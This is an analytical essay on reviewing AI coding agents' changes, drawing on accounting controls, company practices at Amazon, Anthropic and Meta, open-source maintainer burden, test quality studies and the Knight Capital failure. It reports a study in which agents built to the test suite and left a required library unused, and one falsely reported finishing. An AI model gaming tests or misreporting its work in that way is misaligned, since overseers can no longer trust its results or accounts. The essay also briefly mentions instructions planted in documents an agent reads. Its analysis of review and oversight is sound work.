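The search model in the section on patent examiners can show what a team gains by rationing review. The reviewer in that model has four hours a day for 48 changes, 2.4 of them faulty, and needs ten minutes on average to find a fault. This example also assumes that 12 of the changes are risky, that these contain half of the faults, and that a fault in a risky change does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. The table counts the harm from an ordinary fault that escapes review as 1.

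| How the reviewer spends four hours | Cost of escaped defects per day |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes on every change | 8.0 |
| 20 minutes on each of the 12 risky changes, none on the rest | 2.8 |
| 20 minutes on each of 12 changes picked at random, none on the rest | 10.3 |

A perfect risk rating cuts the cost by about two thirds with no extra reviewing, but a useless one is worse than no rating, because three quarters of the changes go unread and the team has no reason to think they are the safe ones. How well rationing works therefore depends heavily on who rates the changes and what they base the rating on.

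### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, many customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's website and shopping app. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

The newspaper, drawing on internal briefs and emails, reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting for 10 March about a "trend of incidents", with AI-assisted changes among the causes. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

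Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, in a statement that Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates to 11 March. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims.

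Other reports complicate both accounts. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* summarises a CNBC report that a reference to generative AI was removed from the memo before the meeting. Amazon could have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. NDTV describes internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which Treadwell announced temporary safety practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes to about 335 critical retail systems. If the practices applied to every engineer, with or without AI, the documents and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. It remains unclear whether anyone at Amazon planned the senior sign-off rule.

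Whether or not the rule existed, it is a natural response to outages, and it can create a backlog. Suppose a team has ten engineers, three of them senior, and each can properly review four changes a day. The team produces 30 changes a day, within its review capacity of 40. If 18 of the 30 need a senior reviewer, the three seniors can review only 12. The backlog grows by six a day and reaches 60 after two working weeks, while the other seven engineers have time to spare.

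The seniors could keep up by spending a third less time on each change. In the search model, a senior who misses 10% of faults given the full time would miss about 22% given two thirds of it. A less experienced colleague who misses 20% but has enough time would then catch slightly more. The rule would also stop rationing review once most changes are AI-assisted, and it would rely on engineers to declare which changes those are. A fixed list of 335 critical systems avoids both problems.

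It is also doubtful that a second approval would have prevented the incident Amazon described. A senior engineer might have known the wiki was out of date, but one who consulted the same page would have agreed with the advice.

### Changes that merge without a second person at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) says it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. A rate of 17,000 a day would still be nearly seven times the May average.

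Those figures cover Anthropic's main repository, which holds most of its code. The team that develops Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a separate repository and has described its reviews in much more detail. Two of its members discussed them in a July interview, published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu said that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that people direct from Slack, landed 65% of the team's product-engineering pull requests. A code owner, a person responsible for the affected part of the code, always reviewed the most critical changes by hand. Claude increasingly did the whole review for changes to the product's outer layers.

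Wu said this had taken the team more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and the team ended human review of particular files once automated review was catching "100% of the issues there". That figure can only cover known issues, so a fault that both Claude and the human reviewers missed would not have lowered it.

The human role at Anthropic shrank quickly. In March, when the company released its AI reviewer to customers, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By October, a classifier (an automated rating step) was deciding whether each Claude Code change needed two human approvers, one or none, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes the company's engineers as "owning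 final approval", which may be more accurate for other teams or an earlier period.

Before a person sees a Claude Code change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code in a fresh session. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team releases it gradually so they can switch off or undo a bad change.

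The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. This gives up maker-checker in its usual sense and relies on automated checks before the merge and on catching and reversing mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable when the mistake is a menu that displays badly, which an employee will notice and the team can fix in an hour, but less so when a change quietly exposes private files.

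Osmani, Lunt and Wang use reverts and incidents to judge whether the team has gone too far in rationing human review. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If we take those figures as exactly double and 40%, total reverts rose by about 20%. The result is encouraging, but like the revert counts at the company that doubled its pull requests, it leaves out faults that developers patch without reverting or never notice.

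The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a more direct test, a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a useful addition, because the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs. But the AI reviewer would also have missed the other two thirds, and newer models may or may not catch more of them.

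The developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every AI reviewer in the team's process is Claude, so they can all miss the same problems. In paddo's logs, another company's model reviewed a change after Claude 51 times, and 29 of these reviews found a serious bug, such as a refund that the software counted twice. But the 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, 12 of the reviews were of one pull request, and some of the bugs were in code added after Claude's review. Paddo also gives no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. GitHub's test, in which adding a second company's model brought only a modest gain, is probably a better guide to the size of the benefit.

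Meta has tried automatic approval on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed and merged hundreds of thousands of changes it rated as low-risk. Meta reverted these a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have low rates of both even if its review caught nothing. Meta also raised the cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk without a loss of safety, which is more informative. Randomly assigning some of the eligible changes to human reviewers would provide better evidence still.

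### Five hundred open pull requests at DataFusion

Anthropic can decide how its own staff and agents submit changes, but an open-source project has to handle whatever strangers submit. Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how the project's maintainers responded.

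Lamb had believed that every contributor deserved a review, because anyone who had learned the project well enough to write a change had shown commitment to it. Once people could use agents, submitting a change no longer showed that commitment. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500. Lamb concluded that these contributors had given their changes less attention than he was trying to give them in review.

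Apache DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. It asks agents to submit changes only with meaningful human oversight, and it closes pull requests more readily when the author ignores questions or pastes in an agent's unedited replies. It also moved automated tests for contributors' pull requests onto the contributors' own GitHub allowances, because on some days test jobs on the project's allowance had waited more than seven hours to start.

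The limit makes contributors choose which changes matter most, so the maintainers don't have to guess. It does little against a growing number of contributors, since 167 accounts with three pull requests each can fill a queue of 500. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and Lamb wrote on 1 December that the queue was still growing.

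Effort is also an imperfect guide to quality, because a careless author's agent may have fixed a real bug and a diligent author can be wrong. Asking the author questions is a better test than counting pull requests, because it shows whether anyone can explain the change. About half of the surveyed Microsoft developers said authors had become less able to do so.

Lamb also worries that maintainers, the project's own checkers, increasingly seem to approve changes solely because a coding agent approved them. He therefore goes through approved pull requests before they merge and asks for changes or explanations. In one case, the tests and code shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the merged version showed clearly how the software's behaviour would change. In the search model, a smaller, clearer change reduces the time a reviewer needs to find a fault, so it helps even if the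 reviewer has no extra hours.

Other projects sort agents' changes in similar ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they did not reject a change just because AI wrote it. They were more willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it merged. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to how the person took part in the current review than to the person's profile. These are survey answers, and a reviewer with 40 changes waiting may be less discerning.

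Hora and Robbes, also cited in the survey, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Some projects are stricter. According to *The Final Bottleneck*, the Pi project automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted. This protects the maintainers' time almost completely, but makes it hard for newcomers to earn trust by contributing.

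### When the maker or the line count sets the risk

A clerk cannot easily change the amount on a supplier's invoice, but a coding agent writes the description of its own pull request and decides whether to submit the work as one large change or several small ones. If the risk rating relies on either of these, the agent, as maker, helps decide whether its work needs a checker.

Even an honest agent can underrate the risk of its own changes. In the online shop example, the agent that misunderstood the rounding rule would describe its work as a minor correction to invoices. A rating based on that description would probably be low, and the change would merge without human review. An agent is most likely to misjudge the risk of changes it has misunderstood, so using its ratings to choose which changes to review could work worse than the random choice in the table above. A separate classifier helps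 if it examines the code and what the code affects, but it may share the misunderstanding if it runs on the same model as the agent.

The number of changed lines is harder to misjudge, but it is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login checks for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem. The reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50. That is fewer than 0.75 issues per 100 lines in the large pull requests and at least one per 100 in the small ones. A size limit also encourages people to split up their changes, as approval limits encourage them to split invoices, and an agent told to keep its pull requests small will do this automatically. The limit can also make two reviewers spend an afternoon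 on a 5,000-line change that only renames a variable.

It is safer for people to decide in advance which parts of the system need a human reviewer. Amazon reportedly did this with its 335 systems, and GitHub's path settings allow it. The Claude Code team always requires human review for some files. According to paddo, these are the files for billing, automatic updates and the test setup. In Anthropic's Claude Approvals, a team can combine such a list with the number of changed lines and a model's risk rating. The strictest matching rule applies, so the size of a change can add a reviewer but cannot remove one that the list requires. The tool reads its rules from the main version of the code, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own approval.

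Lists of protected files can also miss important code. If the shop protects its billing folder but keeps the rounding function in a general utilities folder, a change to that function alters every invoice without touching a protected file. Changes to listed files also have to go to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval when a rule requires only a certain number of approvals, and advises teams to require approval from human code owners and keep those owners' credentials away from agents.

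### Auditing changes that have already merged

However a team sets its ratings, it needs to find out what gets through. The simplest way is to have an engineer re-review a random sample of merged changes. If a share *p* of the merged changes is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the formula gives about 4.9%. A team with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean audits in a row, so that result supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small error rates, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean audits therefore support only an error rate below about 10%.

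A single fault changes the arithmetic, but the audit is still useful.

| Faults found | Audits needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | About 475 |
| 2 | About 630 |

If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that all 300 audits will be clean, so the team should not be surprised to find a problem. The team should also choose the number of audits beforehand, because continuing until the figures look good will overstate its confidence.

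The rule assumes that the auditor finds every fault. If the auditor catches only 70%, 300 clean audits support a fault rate below about 1.4% instead of 1%. If the auditor shares the agent's misunderstanding, no number of audits will reveal it, so the auditor should start from the task rather than the agent's description.

To learn whether it can safely leave out human reviewers, a team also has to audit a sample of the changes that merged without one, and count those separately. Mixing in changes that two people reviewed can hide a problem, because those changes have a lower error rate.

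At 20 minutes each, 300 audits take 100 hours. A team that merges 300 changes a week could spend ten hours a week auditing 30 of them and reach 300 audits in ten weeks, but by then it may be using a newer agent, and the early audits would be weak evidence about it. Even if the audits established an error rate just under 1%, that would still allow nearly three faulty changes a week.

At 17,000 changes a day, a 1% fault rate would mean 170 faulty changes daily. To support a rate below one in 10,000, Anthropic would need 30,000 clean audits, or 10,000 hours of work. Random audits at that scale can rule out a widespread breakdown in review, but they cannot show that rare, damaging faults are under control. Those faults need more intensive checks on the few systems where they could occur.

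### Testing the reviewers themselves

Audits can come back clean because the agent is excellent, even if the reviewer reads nothing, so the team still needs to test the reviewer with planted faults. The 3/*n* rule applies to planted faults too. A reviewer who catches all of 30 realistic ones probably misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind, while catching all of ten shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 26%. A team with several reviewers can pool their results to judge its process, but pooling may hide one careless reviewer.

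Anthropic does something similar with its AI reviewer. Wu said the team adds pull requests that caused incidents to a set of test cases, which it uses to make sure later versions of the reviewer do not get worse. The set is a good source of realistic faults, but it leaves out faults that never set off an alarm and those behind incidents nobody traced. It also does not test the people who approve the riskier changes, who may have come to rely on the AI reviewer's verdict.

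Approval rates and review times are the easiest figures to collect, and they are most useful for choosing which approvals to audit. If a reviewer's approval rate rises from 70% to 95%, the agent has probably improved if audits of the approved changes find no more faults than before, but the reviewer has probably become less careful if they find more. A reviewer who approves 40 changes in an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each, which is enough to check a corrected spelling but not a new refund procedure. The team could start by auditing that hour's approvals, but it should leave them out of the random sample because it chose them for looking suspicious.

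## Where checking code differs from checking a ledger

An auditor who re-reviews a merged change should start from the original task, but the task is often only a sentence or two long. Someone checking an invoice usually has more to go on. Suppose a supplier bills the online shop $1,200 for 400 mailing boxes at $3 each. Suppose also that the shop runs a program every night that deletes the accounts of customers who have not ordered for five years. The shop wants to keep less customer data, so a requester asks a coding agent to make the program delete customers who have been inactive for two years. The agent changes a single 5 to a 2.

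### Order, delivery note and invoice

Many accounting departments use a three-way match before they pay for goods. They compare the purchase order, which states what the buyer ordered and at what price, with a record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. The University of Texas at El Paso pays only when all three agree, according to its *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Otherwise the invoice goes to a folder of exceptions, and payment stops until someone resolves the difference. If the shop's warehouse counted only 380 boxes, the invoice is $60 too high, and a clerk can see this without knowing anything about boxes.

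The match works because different people produce the documents. *Subpart 32.9* of the US government's purchasing rules requires a receiving report or similar government document to support nearly every invoice payment. The document must include the quantity accepted and the signature of the official responsible for acceptance. A supplier who bills for undelivered goods therefore needs a false or careless receipt from inside the agency.

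Services are harder to check than goods. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* explains that for consulting, repairs and other purchases without a receiving report, the finance office compares only the order and the invoice. The office can confirm that a consultant charged the agreed fee, but not that the advice was good. A pull request is more like the consultant's advice than a delivery of goods, because the reviewer can see that it has arrived but must still judge whether it is what the team needed.

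The shop's request used the word "inactive", but the program checks only orders. The requester may consider a customer who logs in every month to download old receipts active, but the program will still delete the account. The shop has no second document that shows which meaning is right.

### Tests written from the code

The agent will probably add a test. It might create a customer whose last order was three years ago and check that the program removes the account. The test passes, but it relies on the same reading of "inactive" as the code, so, like a delivery note that the supplier filled in, it isn't independent evidence.

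Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a language model enforce a fault. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest passed on both versions or failed on both.

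A test that enforces a fault can be worse than no test, because whoever fixes the fault will see the test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. After several changes to the projects, 83–91% of these tests still enforced their faults.

The model had little chance to do better in the experiment, because it had only the code to work from and had to revise each test until the test passed or the attempts ran out. An agent that also has a clear description of the intended behaviour should find more faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that such descriptions did help, but people still had to check the tests' expected results.

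Agents' tests look much better by another measure. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. They then made small changes to the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and counted how many of these changes the tests detected. On average, the agents' tests detected more than the human-written ones, but the lead was smaller on larger projects, where one agent only matched the humans.

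This is good evidence that agents' tests protect working code from later damage, but weaker evidence that they find faults already in the code, because the tests only had to detect differences from the existing version. In a closer look at one agent, Pasternak and colleagues found flawed expectations in the final tests of 75 of 675 runs. In some of these, the agent had recognised the code's faulty behaviour but still kept a test that required it.

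Some developers weed out empty tests by requiring that a test fail if someone reverts the change, a rule quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). The shop's test meets this rule because it would fail on the old program, which would have kept the customer's account. Meeting the rule shows that the test depends on the change, but someone still has to decide whether the change is right.

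### What reviewers accept as evidence

Reviewers seem to know that an agent's tests are weak evidence. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. These appear to be the same respondents whose answers on the burden of review came up in the discussion of open-source projects.

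| What reviewers said | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| They usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
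| They block approval if they run out of time to resolve a doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents used tests more for AI-written changes but were less willing to base approval on them, which is sensible if the agent wrote the tests. The fifth of respondents who rewrite some of the logic come closest to re-keying a wire transfer, since they produce a second version to compare with the first. Reasoning through the critical cases can also provide independent evidence, but only if the reviewer knows what the shop means by "inactive". Among the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common complaint (40.5%) was that the changes may not fit the wider project and its unwritten constraints.

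These are stated standards, and people may not meet them when they are busy. Yu and colleagues followed GitHub reviewers in 2025 and found that they approved more of agents' work and commented less as the reviewers gained experience.

### Books that have to balance

Accounting also has a consistency check that applies to every transaction. In double-entry bookkeeping, the shop records the 380 boxes twice, as a $1,140 debit to packaging costs and a $1,140 credit to the supplier's account. Total debits must equal total credits, and bookkeepers confirm this with a list of all account balances, called a trial balance. If someone types $1,410 on one side, the totals differ by $270, which reveals the error even if nobody predicted that particular mistake.

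The check misses many errors, however. The books would still have balanced if the shop had paid for all 400 boxes. In *Study tips*, a guide for accounting students, Myers (2020) describes six kinds of error that leave the books balanced. A bookkeeper can enter the same wrong amount on both sides, leave out an invoice, swap the debit and the credit, choose the wrong account, choose the wrong type of account, or make two mistakes that cancel out.

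Programming tools also catch some inconsistencies automatically, such as an attempt to multiply a date by a customer's name. But there is no equivalent of the trial balance for most of what a program should do, so someone has to choose which properties to test.

An experiment at Microsoft shows how an agent can neglect a property that nobody tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, or code that other programs can reuse. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could check their work against 222 tests that ran on a small demonstration app.

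Eleven of those 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, the agent had written at least one of four main functions directly into the demonstration app and left the library's version unused or missing. One agent delivered no library but reported that it had finished. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries, which later passed only 148–189.

The tests were accurate and helped the agents get the table's behaviour right. But none of them required the demonstration to use the library, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would have approved work that nobody could reuse. The study covered one task and two models, so it cannot show how common this is.

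### One digit, every night

The box invoice shows the most it can cost the shop, which is $1,200. The agent's one-digit change comes with no such figure, because its effect depends on how often the program runs and what it can access. If 40,000 customers last ordered between two and five years ago, the program will delete all their accounts on the first night.

Two code changes can each be correct and still cause an error together. This is less often a problem in a ledger, where the total of two correct invoices is also correct, although a clerk still has to watch for duplicate invoices and payments that together overdraw the account. Suppose one agent cuts the time a shop keeps accounts after the last order from five years to two, and another adds store credit that customers earn with each order and can use for three years. Each change is safe without the other, and its reviewer approves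 it. Once both merge, the shop deletes accounts holding credit that is still valid for up to a year.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Among *n* changes there are

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 changes a week and 44,850 for 300. Tripling the volume therefore creates about nine times as many pairs. Most of them have nothing to do with each other, but a reviewer who reads one change at a time may not notice the few that do.

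Running all the tests on the combined code helps if one of them covers the combination. Tests can miss problems in the combination when they use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake customer database. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Agents also changed tests in more of their commits (23% against 13%), so they may have improved the projects' testing overall.

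### Knight Capital's missing server

On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, caused a financial loss within an hour. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the error to changes Knight had made over nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

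Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.

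Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled them because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

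The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. This is plausible, because a second technician could have compared the versions on all eight servers without understanding the code. Reviewing the new code again would have helped less, since it worked on all seven servers that had it. A reviewer might have questioned the reused flag, but would have needed to know about Power Peg and the counter that Knight had moved seven years earlier.

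Installing the code in stages did not expose the problem, apparently because the orders that used the flag only began to arrive on 1 August. Knight also missed chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not automatically linked to the router, so it could not stop the router from trading.

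Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This ordinary reconciliation could have shown that the router was buying and selling far more shares than customers had ordered, even if nobody knew why.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by trying to undo the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

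### What a team can undo

Finance and software both have mistakes that are easy to reverse and mistakes that are not.

| Mistake | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The shop records the box invoice in the wrong account | A correcting entry | Decisions based on the wrong accounts |
| The shop pays the wrong supplier | A request for the money, then perhaps a lawsuit | Money the recipient has spent or refuses to return |
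| The nightly program keeps accounts it should delete | Another code change | Data kept for too long |
| The nightly program deletes accounts it should keep | A revert and a restored backup | Lost data that was not in the backup |

A correcting entry is usually simple. In one of Myers's examples, a business records a £10,000 machine as a repair cost, and a two-line entry moves the amount to the right account. Money that has left the bank is much harder to recover, as Citibank found with Revlon's lenders.

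Reverting a code change does not undo what the program has already done. If a change mistakenly deletes some of a shop's accounts and the shop notices the next morning, it can probably restore them from a backup. If it keeps backups for 30 days and the first complaint comes in the third month, the data may be gone. A reviewer therefore needs to consider how much harm a change could do before anyone notices, as well as how quickly the team could revert it.

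The shop could also make the deletion reversible by having the program hide inactive accounts for 90 days before deleting them, so that customers have time to complain. Banks have less freedom to do this with wires, which are final.

### A maker with nothing to gain

Separation of duties exists partly because clerks can steal. A coding agent has no bank account and no relatives who could benefit from fraud. It also has no savings or career to lose, so the threat of dismissal or prosecution cannot deter it as it deters a clerk. Some anti-fraud measures therefore make little sense for agents. For example, banks rotate staff partly so that a newcomer may notice what the previous clerk was hiding, but replacing an agent with another copy of the same model would not bring a different perspective.

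The controls on people are still necessary. A dishonest requester could ask an agent for a change that sends refunds to the requester's own account, and an attacker might plant instructions in a document the agent reads. The team needs an approver the requester does not control, limits on what the agent can access, and a record of who asked for what.

Checkers should also keep the habit of verifying everything the maker reports. The agent that reported finishing a library it had not built gained nothing from the false report, but a checker who believed it would still have been misled.

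An agent cannot be held liable, so a person has to answer for its work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership was one of the main reasons they would stop reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 33.9% wanted a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human-written ones. Demand for a named maintenance owner was similar, at 12.6% for AI-written changes and 13.8% for human-written ones. Respondents seem to have wanted someone who understood the code, not just a named owner.

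Agents also differ from clerks in how their mistakes spread. If 1,000 companies give the same task to 1,000 programmers, each with an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding it, an average of ten companies get faulty code, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If the companies instead use copies of one model that always interpret the task in the same way, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get faulty code and a 99% chance that none do.

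Real agents fall between these extremes, because their output varies from run to run and companies give them different code and instructions. Different products can also share weaknesses. When Pasternak and colleagues had agents from three companies translate tests from one programming language to another, the results were similar on most projects. One advantage of repeated errors is that a team that finds one can search for the same pattern elsewhere and warn others who use the model.

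### Trying a change before approving it

The main advantage of checking software over checking a ledger is that the reviewer can see what a change does before approving it. A bank can send a small test payment to confirm an account number, but this won't reveal a mistake in the amount of the real payment. A shop with a new program for deleting inactive customer accounts can run it on a copy of the database and have it list the accounts it would delete. If the marketing department counts 3,000 customers who have neither ordered nor logged in for two years, and the list has 40,000 names, the reviewer has found the problem without reading any code.

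This works much like a three-way match, because the marketing figure comes from someone who did not write the change. A similar comparison would have helped Citibank's approvers.

Teams can also release a change to a few users first, which limits the damage from common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the shop takes 5,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them, or 50, through new code. A fault that affects one order in 20 will probably show up on the first day, but one that affects one in 10,000 will take an average of 200 days to appear. Knight's experience suggests that the early users also have to use the changed code for this to work.

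For some programs, a team can prove mathematically that the code meets a precise specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. The shop could prove that its refund code never creates or loses a cent, a rule much like double entry. But somebody still has to write the specification. If the specification is that the nightly program deletes exactly those customers who have not ordered for two years, the shop could prove the program correct and it would still delete the account of the customer who logs in for old receipts.

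### What reviewers learn from reading code

Checking an invoice mainly protects money, but code review has other purposes. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied teams at Microsoft through observation, interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, argued that reviews often miss faults that should block a change, and reported that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect.

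The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that this figure does not show what share of defects reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten bugs and also leaves 51 comments about style, 15% of the comments (9 out of 60) are about defects. The percentage is the same for a reviewer who catches three out of ten bugs and leaves 17 other comments (3 out of 20).

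More recent evidence does not settle the matter either, because the company that doubled its pull requests cut back human review and added AI reviewers at the same time.

Even if human review catches few bugs, a team that drops it may understand its own code less well. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help sort 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review, then built a theory of how practitioners think agents are changing it. In this theory, careful reading is one of the main ways developers learn their shared code and teach it to junior colleagues, and shallow reviews weaken the team's understanding, which makes its next reviews worse. The theory is based on practitioners' opinions, and the researchers present it as something to test.

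In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents ranked how they spend their time on AI-written changes. Running the code moved up the ranking, while writing feedback and considering the design moved down. Because feedback and design discussions are among the main ways reviewers teach each other, this is some indirect evidence that they teach each other less when reviewing AI-written code. The survey recorded only rankings, though, so people may be spending as long on these activities as before.

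This knowledge matters more for code than for invoices. A new clerk can match the box invoice in the first week, because the three documents contain everything the check requires. The reviewer of the store credit change has to know that another program deletes old accounts every night, and is much more likely to know this if someone on the team has read that program.
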